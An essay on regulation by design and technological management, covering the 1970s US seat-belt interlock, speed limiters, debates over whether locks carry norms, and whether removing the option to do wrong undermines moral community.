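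The distinction between hard and soft code comes closer to describing degrees of control, but it conflates a design's flexibility with the choice it leaves people. A badge-controlled door that admits a cleaner only in the evening adapts to context, but she still can't choose to enter at noon. A speed hump doesn't adapt at all, but drivers can cross it at any speed if they accept the jolt.

### Four objects near the boundaries

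Scholars have put the speed hump in opposite categories. Yeung calls it a nudge, since nobody has to slow down, and Prifti and colleagues call it hardcoding, since it treats every vehicle alike. It fits best under added cost, because a driver can still cross it fast but will be uncomfortable and may have to pay for repairs. A large enough repair bill would take the hump outside Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge.

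Some hotels attach a heavy weight to each room key so that guests will hand it in at reception before going out. A guest who wants to keep the key still can, but the weight makes it harder to carry. For a guest who is willing to hand it in but tends to forget, the weight is only a reminder. The same design can thus belong to two grades of strength, depending on the user.

An accelerator pedal that stiffens above a certain speed, which Brey describes as a way of saving energy, can belong to three categories, depending on how stiff it gets. A slight stiffening informs the driver through her foot. A firmer one makes speeding tiring. A pedal too stiff for her to press further blocks her, though it might not block a stronger driver. The European systems that cut engine power until the driver pushes the pedal further down are blocks with an override.

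Golf carts are one of Brownsword's examples of technological management. The Belfry, an English golf resort, uses satellite positioning to control its carts, according to Golf Course Architecture's *‘Virtual cart paths’ at Belfry*. Suppose that a club sets its carts to cut out whenever a player drives towards a green. The player cannot override this, but a member of staff who can control the carts remotely can, so it matters who holds the override as well as whether there is one. The player can still get out and walk across the green, though that is little help to someone who cannot walk far.

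### The seat-belt interlock

Between 1973 and 1974 the United States tried a strong form of control on ordinary motorists. Regulations had required seat belts in new cars since 1967, but by 1972 officials had realised that people were not wearing them, as the Center for Public Health Law's *The Seat-Belt Story* (2001) recounts. Buzzers had not solved the problem, and the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes how drivers silenced them by leaving the belt fastened and tucked behind the seat, or by knotting it so that it could not retract.

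The federal road-safety agency wanted airbags or automatic belts, which would protect people even if they did nothing. When it became clear that these would arrive late, the agency required ignition interlocks as an interim measure in new cars without automatic protection, starting on 15 August 1973. In Yeung's terms, the agency had used a buzzer to encourage people to wear belts, planned to use airbags to soften the harm, and now used the interlock to try to prevent people from driving unbelted.

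One sensor in each front seat detected weight and another detected whether the belt had come out of its reel. According to The Detroit Bureau, a primitive logic circuit let the car start only if everyone in the front seats had sat down before pulling out their belts. If a belt came undone during the journey, an alarm sounded.

Owners of interlock cars could cheat the system more reliably by disconnecting it than by buckling the belts and stuffing them under the seat. Brey, following the design theorist Donald Norman, says the second method was easy, but it was one of the tricks the interlock was supposed to defeat, and a circuit that checked the order of events should have done so. His description fits the earlier buzzers better.

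The interlock required belts even when there was no reason to fasten them. It registered a heavy package on the passenger seat as a passenger, so the driver had to buckle the package in before the car would start. It also made no distinction between a long journey and moving the car a few feet along a drive. The equipment was also unreliable. Brey reports that it often buzzed wrongly and stopped the engine, even when drivers had fastened their belts.

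The Department of Transportation, however, estimated that interlocks would save 7,000 lives and prevent 340,000 injuries a year, figures that Brownsword takes from the legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst. Americans had already been driving cars with the interlock for months when they rejected it, though Brownsword calls it a proposal.

Many drivers hated the interlock. Some had it removed, and others went to court, arguing that it violated their civil liberties. A firm called Merit Enterprise sent out a circular offering owners of new cars a way around it. In February 1974 a man in New Jersey wrote to his congressman about the circular, protesting against people who "make a buck" by making good laws unworkable. His letter survives in the correspondence of the road-safety agency, NHTSA.

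Most of the letters that reached Congress opposed the interlock. In August 1974 the House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement, along with the buzzer, leaving only a warning light. Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* attributed the vote to the volume and vehemence of constituents' mail. Congress then prohibited the agency from requiring interlocks. Mother Jones (1977) reported that some congressional staff, whom it did not name, believed Ford had written the amendment. It argued that carmakers had used the interlock to get rid of airbags, then used public anger to get rid of the interlock. This is compatible with Time's account, since carmakers could have exploited anger they didn't create.

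Mashaw and Harfst think that Congress was defending the car as a private space. Supporters of the interlock had compared it with vaccines and with the guards on factory machines, but legislators did not think a family car was comparable to a disease or a workplace. The later history of such devices gives this reading some support. Gavaghan notes that speed limiters have long been compulsory on heavy lorries in Europe, and that since 2012 New Zealand courts have been able to order serious or repeat drink-drivers to use an alcohol interlock, which requires a breath test before the engine will start. Blocks seem to last longer when they apply to working vehicles or convicted drivers than when they apply to everybody's car.

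No American state required adults to wear seat belts in 1974, and New York became the first to do so ten years later. Brey is therefore mistaken in writing that, after the repeal, wearing a belt went back to being mandatory without being mechanically enforced. The regulation placed a duty on manufacturers, whose cars then made drivers do something the law had never required of them.

The effect on belt use faded quickly. A later government survey, reported by Automotive Fleet, found that 29.2 per cent of people driving 1974 models wore belts, compared with 24.2 per cent in 1975 models and 21.1 per cent in 1976 models. Drivers of newer cars had usually worn belts more often, and the agency attributed the reversal to the interlocks still fitted to some of the older cars. This suggests that the device changed behaviour where it survived, although about seven in ten drivers of 1974 models, which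 were built to prevent unbelted driving, were not wearing belts by then.

The political effect lasted longer. Thirty years on, the agency could still require nothing stronger than a chime of four to eight seconds, which the Transportation Research Board called ineffective. The public may have been ready for something stronger. In a study by an insurance industry institute, reported in The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, about 80 per cent of participants said they would accept an interlock that kept the car from shifting into gear, while only 32 per cent favoured one that kept it from starting. The two questions differed slightly, so the gap is probably smaller than it looks, but people evidently cared how an interlock stopped them from driving unbelted.

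### Applying a rule without judgement

The interlock was meant to get people to wear seat belts, but its sensors could register only weight and the movement of a belt. That was usually enough, though the car treated a heavy package on the seat as an unbelted passenger. A police officer who looked through the window would have waved the driver on without needing a written exception for packages, because she would have known what seat belts are for. An engineer has to think of the package in advance and find a sensor that can tell it from a child.

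*Design-based regulation and patient safety* (Yeung and Dixon-Woods, 2010) describes technical constraints as self-executing, which means that nobody is present to notice when the result is absurd. A driver whose engine would not start despite a fastened belt had nobody to appeal to. Better components could have prevented the false alarms, but not the problem with the package, because in that case the interlock was working as its designers intended.

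The same problem can be more dangerous when a design limits speed. Gavaghan quotes a spokesperson for the British motoring organisation the AA, who warned that a limiter could stop an overtaking driver from accelerating to avoid a head-on collision. Prifti (2024), in *The theory of ‘Regulation By Design’*, likewise expects rigid speed caps to do harm in emergencies. Neither source gives figures for how often this happens, and any such harm would have to be weighed against the crashes that lower speeds prevent. Even if a cap saved lives overall, it could still kill somebody whom a human enforcer would have excused for speeding.

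An override is the obvious answer, although it is as easy to use for a bad reason as for a good one. A release button on the interlock would have let the driver with the package start her car, but it would also have let anyone who simply disliked belts do the same. Virginia's speed limiter deals with this by allowing only two overrides, whatever the driver's reason, so a driver who has used both out of impatience has none left for an emergency.

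Yeung thinks that networked systems could avoid some of this bluntness. A speed hump slows an ambulance on its way to a patient, whereas software that could identify the ambulance could let it through. Doing the same for a motorist driving her injured child to hospital would require much more information about who was in the car and why, and the designers would still have to decide in advance which reasons were good enough.

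## Technological management and the people subject to it

Brownsword uses the term "technological management" for design that replaces a rule instead of helping to enforce one. *In the year 2061* (Brownsword, 2015) predicted that by 2061 such design would be a significant means of regulation, alongside legal, moral and social norms. That year is the centenary of *The Concept of Law*, in which the philosopher H. L. A. Hart described law as a system of rules.

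In *The Death of Law*, Lucy quotes the article's definition of technological management as a strategy "typically involving the design of products or places, or the automation of processes". The strategy "seeks to exclude" either "the possibility of certain actions" that might otherwise "be subject only to rule regulation" or "human agents who otherwise would be implicated in the regulated activities".

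Phone use in cars illustrates both branches. Brownsword suggests that regulators could disable phones while their owners are driving, which would exclude the act, though the driver might still want to make the call. Self-driving cars would exclude the driver. Everyone in the car would be a passenger and free to phone, so the rule against phoning at the wheel would no longer apply to anyone.

A design may exclude potential victims as well as potential rule-breakers. When a factory hands a dangerous press to a robot, no worker can lose a finger in it. This prevents the injury without stopping anyone from doing something they wanted to do, so technological management covers much more than locks. Lucy adds "and" to Brownsword's "or" between these two groups, since one design can exclude both. The shop with locked exit doors in *Law, Technology and Society* comes close to this, because it also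 refuses entry to people whose records suggest they are dishonest or unable to pay. Those people have not yet tried to steal anything, and some of them never would have.

The word "seeks" implies that technological management can fail. Lucy notes that regulators who use it must keep checking whether their design produces the behaviour they wanted, and repair the design if it does not.

Brownsword breaks the process into steps, which a golf club can illustrate. The club's committee believes that players ought not to drive their carts on to the greens. It could make this a rule with a penalty, but instead it has the carts programmed to stop at the edge of each green, intending the same result. The player then experiences the committee's "ought" only as a limit on where the cart can go. Brownsword adds that regulators differ in how openly they do this, and in how much debate they allow about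 the original belief or the choice of a technical solution.

### Three regulatory registers

Brownsword sorts regulators' signals into three registers. In the moral register, a regulator signals that an act is wrong. In the prudential register, the regulator signals that the act is against a person's own interests, perhaps because it carries a fine. In the register of practicability or possibility, the regulator signals that nobody can do it. Moral and prudential signals are normative because they concern what people ought to do and leave them able to do something else.

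An airport terminal combines these registers. Passengers can break the rules about smoking, parking and unattended bags if they are prepared to take the consequences. But the only route from check-in to the gate runs through a security zone, so even passengers who disapprove of the zone must go through it to reach the plane.

Some machines try to influence conduct without controlling what people can do. Brownsword counts both a roadside display that flashes at speeding drivers and a motorway sign suggesting a break as normative signals, because drivers can ignore them.

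He worries that the complexion of the regulatory environment, his term for the mix of registers that people live with, may drift from the moral to the prudential, and then to the merely possible and impossible. People would then have fewer occasions to do the right thing because it is right, which matters only if moral choice has the value he gives it.

The first part of this drift began long before computers. Criminal law traditionally punished people who meant to do wrong. From the mid-nineteenth century, English and American courts accepted that they could convict sellers of adulterated food, or firms that polluted rivers, without proof of intent or negligence. Brownsword, drawing on a 1933 article by the American jurist Francis Sayre, describes this kind of liability as mostly "a tax on business". A dairy that budgets for its fines treats them as a business expense, even if Parliament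 meant them to condemn the sale of watered milk.

Brownsword traces the later part to a change in how regulators think. He borrows a puzzle from the lawyer John Frank Weaver about a robot babysitter in a shopping mall. The robot is watching a child responsibly, but the child runs out of the play area and trips an elderly woman. A traditional lawyer asks whether the parents were at fault. A policy-maker wants everyone to agree on a compensation scheme before shops may use such robots. A technocrat looks for something like an invisible fence that would keep the child in. If the fence works, the accident doesn't happen, so nobody has any reason to ask about fault.

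Brownsword, in *Technology As Regulation*, expects that discontent with law's imperfect, human ways will build support for such tools, but he also expects resistance. The American seat-belt interlock met a lot of resistance. Speed assistance in Europe also turned out less restrictive than he had suggested in 2019, when he interpreted the EU's plan as technological management. The Dutch town of Drachten removed its traffic signs, parking meters and marked parking spaces, and Brownsword reports that drivers, cyclists and pedestrians there behaved responsibly and communicated with one another. One town's experiment is slim evidence about motorways, but it shows that regulators sometimes remove signals instead of enforcing them through technology.

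How much moral signalling is lost when a design replaces a rule also depends on how people understood the rule. Many drivers probably treat the threat of a speeding ticket as a cost, much as the dairy treats its fines, so little would be lost for them if a speed cap replaced it. More would be lost if a design made it impossible to hit another person, because most people understand the rule against hitting in moral terms.

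### Four people who drive at 50

A techno-managed regulatee is a person who complies because the design leaves her no other practical option. The term draws on Brownsword's vocabulary, and the idea is close to his remark that technological management limits people's "practical (not the paper) options". A roadside camera that recorded her driving at 50 km/h could not distinguish her from three other kinds of driver.

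The principled driver keeps to 50 because she thinks she ought to, and she would do so even without cameras or fines. Without the speed limit itself, she might speed up if she had only wanted to obey the law, but not if she had been thinking of children crossing the road.

The frightened driver keeps to 50 because he cannot afford a fine. He acts out of self-interest, and once he learns that the speed camera is an empty box, he will drive at whatever speed suits him. But he has still been making a choice, weighing the time he would save against the money he might lose.

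A conditioned driver limits her speed because of past training, without having a reason in mind. Suppose her seat used to give her an unpleasant jolt whenever she passed 50, until she began to ease off the pedal without thinking. If somebody disconnected the seat, she would probably keep easing off for a while, and the habit might then fade. She could also notice the habit and decide to speed up anyway.

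A techno-managed driver cannot exceed her car's speed cap, even if she is aware of it. The clearest example is a driver with her foot to the floor. The car alone explains her speed, and she would accelerate at once if the cap were removed. A less dramatic example is a driver who has stopped thinking about speed limits because the car enforces them. She has formed no intention to keep to the limit or to break it, so nobody, perhaps including her, can say what she would do without the cap.

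Someone who drives a capped car is not necessarily a techno-managed regulatee. Lucy points out that people may comply with a requirement for what they regard as good reason even when they could not have breached it, and that they exercise agency in reaching this judgement. A principled driver would have driven at 50 anyway, so the cap does not affect her speed. An observer could tell whether she is such a driver only if the cap were removed.

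People can disagree about what counts as "practicable". The airport passenger could avoid the security zone by going home, so she has no other option only if she wants to fly. Skill also matters, since a mechanic may need only twenty minutes to defeat a cap that an ordinary owner cannot. Lucy accepts that hackers can attack these systems, but observes that few people who live with the systems have the means even to assess how they work. Ződi and Bódig (2025) likewise treat an option as closed when it is "implausibly difficult" as well as when it is impossible.

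### Does a lock contain a norm?

Brownsword considers technological management a non-normative part of the regulatory environment, which also contains laws and customs. He reasons that removing an option by design involves no "ought". On this view, a person stopped by a lock has not obeyed a norm, broken one or argued about what it means, because the lock contains no norm.

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt thinks that technology has a normativity of its own. In *Legal and Technological Normativity*, Hildebrandt (2008) calls legal and technological normativity "more (and less) than twin sisters". Ződi and Bódig (2025), two legal theorists who disagree with both her and Brownsword, report her argument in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*. They describe technological normativity as the capacity of a device or infrastructure to invite or enforce some kinds of behaviour and inhibit or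 prohibit others, whether or not anyone intended the effect.

Hildebrandt adapts the philosopher John Searle's distinction between two kinds of rule. Regulative rules govern something people could do without them, as table manners govern eating. Constitutive rules create the activity, as the rules of chess do, so sliding a bishop sideways is not a chess move. Hildebrandt calls a technology regulative when it steers people but leaves them a choice, and constitutive when it makes non-compliance impossible.

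Hildebrandt does not regard technological norms as equivalent to legal ones. Hart's best-known example of a rule forbids vehicles in a park, and lawyers have argued ever since about whether it covers bicycles. A row of bollards keeps out cars and lets bicycles through without that argument. *Three types of normativity*, from her later research project COHUBICOL, connects the ambiguity of written language with people's ability to contest a norm. Rouvroy and Poullet (2017) add that people can also contest technical constraints, but find it hard to organise a challenge to a system that is opaque and seems to work in the only obvious way.

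Ződi and Bódig argue that guidance is normative only if it works through compliance, and that a person can comply only while non-compliance remains a practical option. They therefore agree with Brownsword that a lock does not guide the person it stops. But they think the guidance has moved to other people, such as those who design, install, control or profit from the lock. When a golf club replaces its penalty for players with programmed carts, for example, the staff who choose the settings become the people with a rule to follow. Ződi and Bódig conclude that regulation is always normative for some people and non-normative for others, so calling a whole technique "non-normative" is misleading. They also reject Hildebrandt's separate category because it sets aside designers' intentions and legal duties.

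### A password prompt and a capped car

Suppose a login screen requires a password that a stranger does not know. Brownsword would find only a "cannot" in the mechanism, though the stranger may also take the prompt as a sign that the owner wants her to stay out. Hildebrandt's constitutive category suits this case well, since without the password there is no session in which the stranger could misbehave. Ződi and Bódig would say that the prompt does not guide the stranger, and would focus on the administrator who decides who gets a password.

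Now suppose that someone has left the password on a sticky note beside the screen. The stranger can log in, and whether she does depends on her scruples or her fear of discovery. The prompt has become regulative in Hildebrandt's sense, and Brownsword and Ződi and Bódig would all now accept that an "ought" could apply to her. Yet the software hasn't changed. Nobody can tell from the code alone whether a prompt leaves a person a choice, because that depends partly on what the person knows.

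The car that cannot exceed 50 is a harder case for Hildebrandt. Her scheme makes the cap constitutive because it rules out non-compliance, but the cap removes one way of driving without creating the activity. People drove before there were caps, and the driver knows what speeding would be. For Brownsword, the cap means that the driver cannot speed, while the limit on the roadside sign is still a rule about what she ought to do. For Ződi and Bódig, the cap gives her no guidance about her speed, though the manufacturer may have detailed rules to follow. She could also disable the cap by cutting a wire. Her choice is then whether to tamper with the car, and a rule against tampering can guide that choice in the ordinary way.

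Ződi and Bódig deal with both cases best, because they ask whom a constraint guides before deciding whether it is normative. But their claim that regulation is always normative for somebody goes too far, since a farmer who padlocks his own gate guides nobody else. Ződi and Bódig are also closer to Brownsword than their criticism suggests. His account of the process begins with a regulator's "ought", and they acknowledge that he noticed the shift towards designers. His label usefully keeps attention on the person at the lock, whom nobody asks to decide anything.

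Lucy raises a difficulty for any account that relies on designers. Software that learns from data may increasingly generate constraints in ways that people cannot explain, and it would be hard to build respect for human agency into such a system. Ződi and Bódig replied in 2025 that this was hypothetical. Their account would fail only if no person or organisation were responsible for how the system affects people, and a firm still chooses to install software even when it does not understand how it works.

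### Lucy's obituary for law

*In the Year 2061*, the University of Bristol's notice for a lecture Brownsword gave in 2014, reports his prediction that the domain of law will have shrunk by 2061 as rules give way to technological management. Lucy goes further and predicts that law will die. He expects Hart's account of law to be redundant by about 2041.

Lucy uses "law" to mean regulation through rules, combined with a way of judging people he calls law's abstract judgement. Modern courts treat people as alike in their basic capacities and rights, hold them to general standards and accept few excuses. In an English negligence case, a driver who crashed into someone cannot defend himself by saying that he was getting divorced, had flu and had slept badly. Lucy compares this to an artwork in which eleven people wear one enormous red coat, so that onlookers can tell they are different people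 but can see little else about them. Feudal law, by contrast, gave a knight and a serf different rights. Technological management does not require regulators to treat people alike, and they can drop general standards whenever something else works better.

Lucy's first reason for expecting law to die is that lawyers, insurers and politicians have come to regard litigation as a disease. American federal courts resolved 15.2 per cent of civil cases at trial in 1940, but only 1.8 per cent in 2002. Civil trials in Ontario fell from roughly 5,000 a year in the mid-1970s to just over 1,000 in 2003. English judges began to penalise parties who refused mediation, sometimes by denying the winner its costs. Lucy argues that if disputes are the disease, the boldest cure is to make them impossible, with contracts that nobody can breach and cars that nobody can drive negligently.

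These figures show a decline in trials, not a decline in law. Lucy himself notes that the countries concerned have never had more statutes or more lawyers. People who settle out of court usually bargain over what a judge would have decided, so the rules still affect the result. The causes he lists, such as new court procedures and judges who encourage settlement, have little to do with technology. They may show a desire to avoid disputes, but they do not show that regulators will use locks to satisfy it.

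His other reason comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who used the word "governmentality" for the many ways in which authorities and individuals direct conduct, from running a household to managing the health of a population. Lucy argues that authorities who take charge of people's lives in this way need continuous means of correction, and that technological management provides them. Ződi and Bódig object that governmentality works through people's agency, whereas technological management, as Lucy describes it, bypasses it. Lucy had anticipated this objection. He says that authorities used to work through agency because they had no alternative, and that technological management now gives them one.

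Ződi and Bódig call the prediction of law's death "premature at best". They think Lucy and Brownsword sometimes mistake the older parts of law, such as crime, contract and negligence, for the whole of it. A duty not to injure people carelessly leaves a building's owner to work out what precautions to take, while a duty to fit a fire alarm of a certain specification leaves her very little to decide. Governments have issued a great number of these detailed rules since the 1960s and 1970s, and many would convert easily into a checklist and then into software. On this view, technological controls such as locks continue a kind of regulation that law already used.

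Ződi and Bódig expect the different methods to continue side by side, in shifting proportions. Governments face constant demand for regulation and find it hard to pay for enough inspectors, which makes a technical solution attractive. Online platforms already control their users mainly through code, but legislators have begun to regulate the platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons for their decisions and run a complaints system, but it leaves much of the content of the rules to the companies. This does not especially reassure Ződi and Bódig, because a few powerful firms often understand the technology better than the officials who supervise them, and nothing guarantees that public authorities will keep a reasonable balance.

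Speed limiters fit this mixed picture better than they fit the claim that law is dying. Virginia's device depends on a statute, the courts and a supervising agency, although Lucy is right that carmakers could cap every car's speed without legislation.

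## The argument that moral community needs the option to do wrong

Even if law survives alongside speed caps and locked doors, people who live among many such devices may lose something that rules left them. Brownsword thinks they may lose their moral community, by which he means a group whose members try to do the right thing for the right reason. His argument has four steps:

1. A moral community values its members' doing the right thing for the right reason.
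2. People can do this only if they have a real option of doing wrong.
3. Technological management removes that option.
4. So pervasive technological management undermines moral community.

On this view, a person acts for the right reason when she does something because she judges that morality requires it. A driver who keeps to 50 km/h only for fear of a fine fails this test, though he obeys the law. Brownsword (2005), in *Code, control, and choice*, cites the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who holds that modern law demands only outward conformity but must leave people able to follow it out of respect for the law. A speed limit backed by fines leaves drivers able to do so, but if Brownsword's argument is sound, a device that caps the car's speed does not.

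### The chaplain in *A Clockwork Orange*

In *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?*, Brownsword (2006) introduces the problem through Anthony Burgess's 1962 novel *A Clockwork Orange*. Its narrator, Alex, is a teenager who beats and robs people for fun. The state treats him with Ludovico's Technique, an aversion therapy that leaves him too afraid of pain to be violent. Dr Brodsky, who pioneered the treatment, is content because he cares only about cutting crime. The prison chaplain objects that Alex "ceases also to be a creature capable of moral choice".

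The chaplain would even say that choosing to do wrong is better than doing right through conditioning. Brownsword broadly sides with him against Brodsky but rejects this claim because it would rank the chance to lead a moral life above the chance to live at all, for Alex and for his victims, yet "Before there can be a moral life, there has to be life." Brownsword instead takes the milder view that choosing to do right for the right reason is better than doing right through conditioning.

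This concession greatly weakens his argument. The milder view compares two ways of behaving well, so it gives no reason to leave Alex untreated if he would otherwise keep beating people.

Ludovico's Technique also differs from most technological management because it changes Alex himself, much as a jolting seat might train a driver to slow down. A locked library door would keep Alex away from the elderly readers inside without changing him. Someone could therefore share the chaplain's horror at the treatment without objecting to the door.

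### East coast and West coast

Brownsword uses Lessig's labels for statutes and software to name two imaginary communities. The East coast community resembles existing societies. Its regulators use laws, social pressure and markets, with mixed success, and someone like Alex could exist there. West coast regulators rely on technology alone. They either ensure by design that there are no people like Alex or build in controls that make such people harmless.

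Brownsword assumes that the West coast's regulators mean well, to make that coast as attractive as possible. In the 2005 version, they build in whatever moral code the person choosing between the coasts prefers. Since different people would prefer different codes, he later assumed only that the regulators follow their best understanding of morality. Both assumptions set aside the danger of a tyrant whose rules are impossible to break, leaving the question of whether a place where everyone behaves well could still lack something important.

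Brownsword thinks West coasters would lack three kinds of choice that East coasters have. East coasters can decide whether to aspire to a moral life, help settle what the rules should be, and decide whether to follow them. He suggests calling the loss of these choices a denial of human dignity. He also quotes Lessig's observation that where code works well, "there is no civil disobedience".

Brownsword still could not choose, and he ended the 2005 article by calling the choice "a remarkably difficult call". Rejecting a system that guaranteed good conduct seemed perverse to him, yet he sensed that the West coast was a place to avoid. He wondered whether this was only a lawyer's or moralist's instinct for self-preservation. A year later he suggested that he might never quite have believed his own assumption about saintly regulators. If so, part of his reluctance was distrust of powerful people,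 which is a reason to limit their power whether or not moral choice has any special value.

### What the victims could say

A society that lets Alex choose between right and wrong puts other people at risk. Alex may become a better person, but the people he attacks along the way still suffer. Brownsword makes this objection forcefully himself. He argues that no punishment can make up for an innocent person's death, and he asks how Alex's reformers would feel if they finally set somebody like him on the right road and another young thug then picked him as a first victim.

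Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, find a similar protest in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. Ivan tells his brother about a couple who systematically abuse their little daughter. People say that without such things nobody could have known good and evil, and Ivan asks why anyone should know them "when it costs so much".

Ivan's question suggests that the value of doing right for the right reason, though real, cannot justify imposing grave risks on people who never agreed to bear them. The objection has less force when the harm is small. If a child steals a bar of chocolate and later repents, the shopkeeper's loss is perhaps tolerable as part of the child's upbringing, but a pedestrian killed by a speeding driver has lost everything. Victims are also members of the moral community. The dead cannot act well, and people afraid to leave the house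 have fewer chances to do so, so even a person who cared only about moral community would have a reason to prevent some crimes by force.

Brownsword supposes that almost everyone on the East coast behaves well by choice, with only an occasional Alex, so that the two coasts are equally safe. He then prefers the East, because its people help to make the rules and understand what it would be to do wrong. But he thinks the difference would matter less than one might expect, since people on both coasts would be busy "getting a life" and would rarely need to struggle heroically with temptation. The real East coast is not that safe, and he asks of it, "Is it sensible to prefer morality to mortality?" So the first premise may well be true without giving much reason to reject a lock that would save lives.

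### A right choice with no alternative

In 1969 Frankfurt attacked the principle that people are responsible for what they do only if they could have done otherwise. Persson and Savulescu apply his argument to good conduct. Suppose a woman finds a wallet full of cash and decides to hand it in because the owner will need the money. Unknown to her, a device in her brain would have made her decide to hand it in if she had been about to decide to keep it. The device never activates. She weighs the matter and makes up her mind as anyone else might, so she seems to deserve the same praise, although she could not have kept the wallet.

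If that is right, the second premise is false as stated, because the woman does the right thing for the right reason even though she has no option to do wrong.

In *Moral Blindness* (2016), the philosopher John Harris disputes examples of this kind by pointing to John Locke's story of a man who happily stays in a room to talk to someone, not knowing the door is locked. Locke thought the man stays voluntarily but is not at liberty to leave. Persson and Savulescu reply that he also stays freely. If he wonders about the door but does not check it because he wants to stay anyway, he freely declines to find out. They think it would be odd if whether he stays freely depended on what he would have found.

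Harris answers that people can plainly lose a freedom without ever noticing, and he seems right about that. In one of his examples, an official cancels a woman's passport without telling her, and she happens not to travel. In another, a seriously ill woman hoards painkillers in case she wants to end her life. Somebody swaps them for sugar pills, and she dies without reaching for them. But suppose the first woman stayed at home all year to nurse her father. The cancellation wronged her without making her any less kind. A hidden block can therefore take away someone's freedom and leave her motives as good as they were.

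Harris also objects that if people can be responsible without having an alternative, we must give up the principle that "ought" implies "can", which says that people can be obliged to do only what they are able to do. Persson and Savulescu deny that this follows. A person who ought to stay in the room is able to stay, even if the door is locked. By the same reasoning, the driver of a capped car can have a duty to keep to 50, because she is able to do so.

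A more sweeping challenge is that science might show that nobody ever makes a real choice. Brownsword admits that he does not know how to settle this, but he points out that such a finding would not help the West coast, because the regulators there also suppose that they are freely choosing to do right.

### When people know about the lock

Frankfurt's device controls decisions, while most locks control only actions. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* makes the related point that an intervention restricting only what a person can do may leave her with immoral motives she cannot act on. A thief who does not know that a shop's exit is locked can still decide whether to steal, but one who knows about the lock has little to decide.

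The woman with the wallet deliberated normally because she knew nothing of the device, but drivers of capped cars usually know about the cap. Such a driver can believe that 50 is the right speed and be glad that her car keeps to it, but she cannot seriously consider whether to drive at 70.

Young (2020), in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, discusses a world whose inhabitants know that a machine will stop them from doing anything grossly immoral. He argues that in our world, a person deserves praise for refraining from such an act because she is aware that she could have done it. In the machine's world, people seem unable to tell whether they or anyone else deserve praise for refraining. This is a greater problem for a community than for an individual. A driver may know that she would keep to 50 without her speed cap, but her neighbours cannot tell, and people who share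 a road decide whom to trust partly by watching one another.

If people didn't know about the lock, they would deliberate normally again, but they couldn't object to it. Brownsword considers whether West coast regulators could tell people about the locks, who might then rebel or ask for a share in the decisions. He thinks sufficiently clever engineers could design around a rebellion, but giving people a genuine say would mean returning to East coast regulation. Regulators could also offer tests of virtue in virtual reality, though he doubts these could match real ones. The second premise therefore keeps some force against locks that people know about, while secret locks prevent the public debate that Brownsword values just as highly.

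### One lock and many choices

The third premise is true of a single act. A driver whose car cannot go faster than 50 cannot choose to obey the speed limit, but she can still choose whether to give a cyclist room, whether to drive home after three glasses of wine and whether to leave a note on a car she has scraped. One device leaves her most of her moral choices on the road, which is why the word "pervasive" is necessary in the conclusion.

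Brownsword does not say how much technological management would be too much. Counting the devices would not settle the question, because one cell door restricts a person more than a hundred ticket barriers do. The kind of choice also matters, since a society might leave people free to be rude and unpunctual while blocking every act that could seriously hurt someone.

Regulators also tend to add devices one at a time, each for a good reason, so perhaps no single device will cause the damage. Brownsword asks whether a community that starts to regulate through design can stop before it relies on design entirely. The American seat-belt interlock suggests that it can, since Congress reversed course after that one device. However, his 2005 definition of a regulator covers only governments. People also meet locks installed by employers, shops and software companies, and no legislature votes on how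 many there should be in total.

### The God Machine and the freedom to fall

In 2012 Savulescu and Persson imagined the God Machine, a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and can alter them within nanoseconds without the person noticing. When somebody is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, or has just decided to, the machine makes him change his mind or forget the idea. It does not prevent lesser wrongs such as theft and tax evasion. Savulescu and Persson accept that interfering with freedom is bad in itself, so the machine may interfere only to prevent something worse.

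They developed the idea during a dispute with Harris about whether drugs and other biomedical treatments could make people morally better. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) had appealed to Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says he made human beings "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". On Harris's reading, even God could not have made falling impossible and left people free. Knowing what is good gives us the means to stand, and freedom lies in the gap between knowing it and doing it. Without that gap, he argues, goodness is no longer a choice: "There is no virtue in doing what you must." He would rather improve people through education and by teaching them to imagine being on the receiving end of their own conduct.

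Tom Douglas, a philosopher who favours some biomedical treatments, doubts that Milton's line supports Harris's argument. In his reply, *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, he points out that people often fail to behave well. The line is therefore believable only if it means that people are capable of behaving well, and a capable person might still welcome help resisting temptation.

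Harris's remark about virtue also applies to only some of the people under the machine. The man who forgets his plan to kill shows no virtue, and Persson and Savulescu agree, since they do not claim that the machine improves anyone's motives. But someone who cares about other people, and so never considers killing, has the same motives with or without the machine, like the woman with the wallet.

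Harris called the machine horrific, compared living under it to slavery and objected that it would stop people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu answer that people could still learn from lesser wrongs, and that whatever a torturer might learn is not worth the torture. They compare the machine with laws, which also restrict freedom without enslaving anyone, though they admit that the machine goes further by removing the ability to offend. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes their 2012 verdict that any loss "would be outweighed by the fact that there are no victims". They have the stronger argument about murder and torture, because it is hard to see how the freedom to decide on a murder could be worth somebody's life.

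The machine's method is harder to defend than its aim. Harris imagines it concluding that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and engineering future children to have neither. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the borderline cases. Some acts, such as torturing innocent people, would stay permanently forbidden, and the machine would interfere with any members about to vote to allow them. A community that accepted this would give up part of its say over the rules as well as the option of breaking them.

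Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, objects to the machine even when it does nothing. He borrows an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which a kind master never interferes with his slave. Most people would say the slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Sparrow argues that a machine able to change murderous intentions could change any others, so those who live under it have lost their freedom altogether. "Altogether" seems too strong for people who can do nearly everything they did before, but his point does distinguish between kinds of lock. A padlock on a gun cabinet can do only one thing, whereas whoever controls the software in a networked car may be able to lower its speed cap from 50 to 30, or to zero.

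### Using technology only to catch offenders

Brownsword looks for a regime between his two coasts. A regulator can use technology before an offence to make it impossible, during or after it to identify the offender, or during correction to stop him from doing it again. Brownsword's first proposal permits technology only for detecting offences and bringing offenders to court. Nobody would engineer Alex to be peaceful or treat him with Ludovico's Technique. He could still commit any crime, but if the equipment worked he would face punishment every time.

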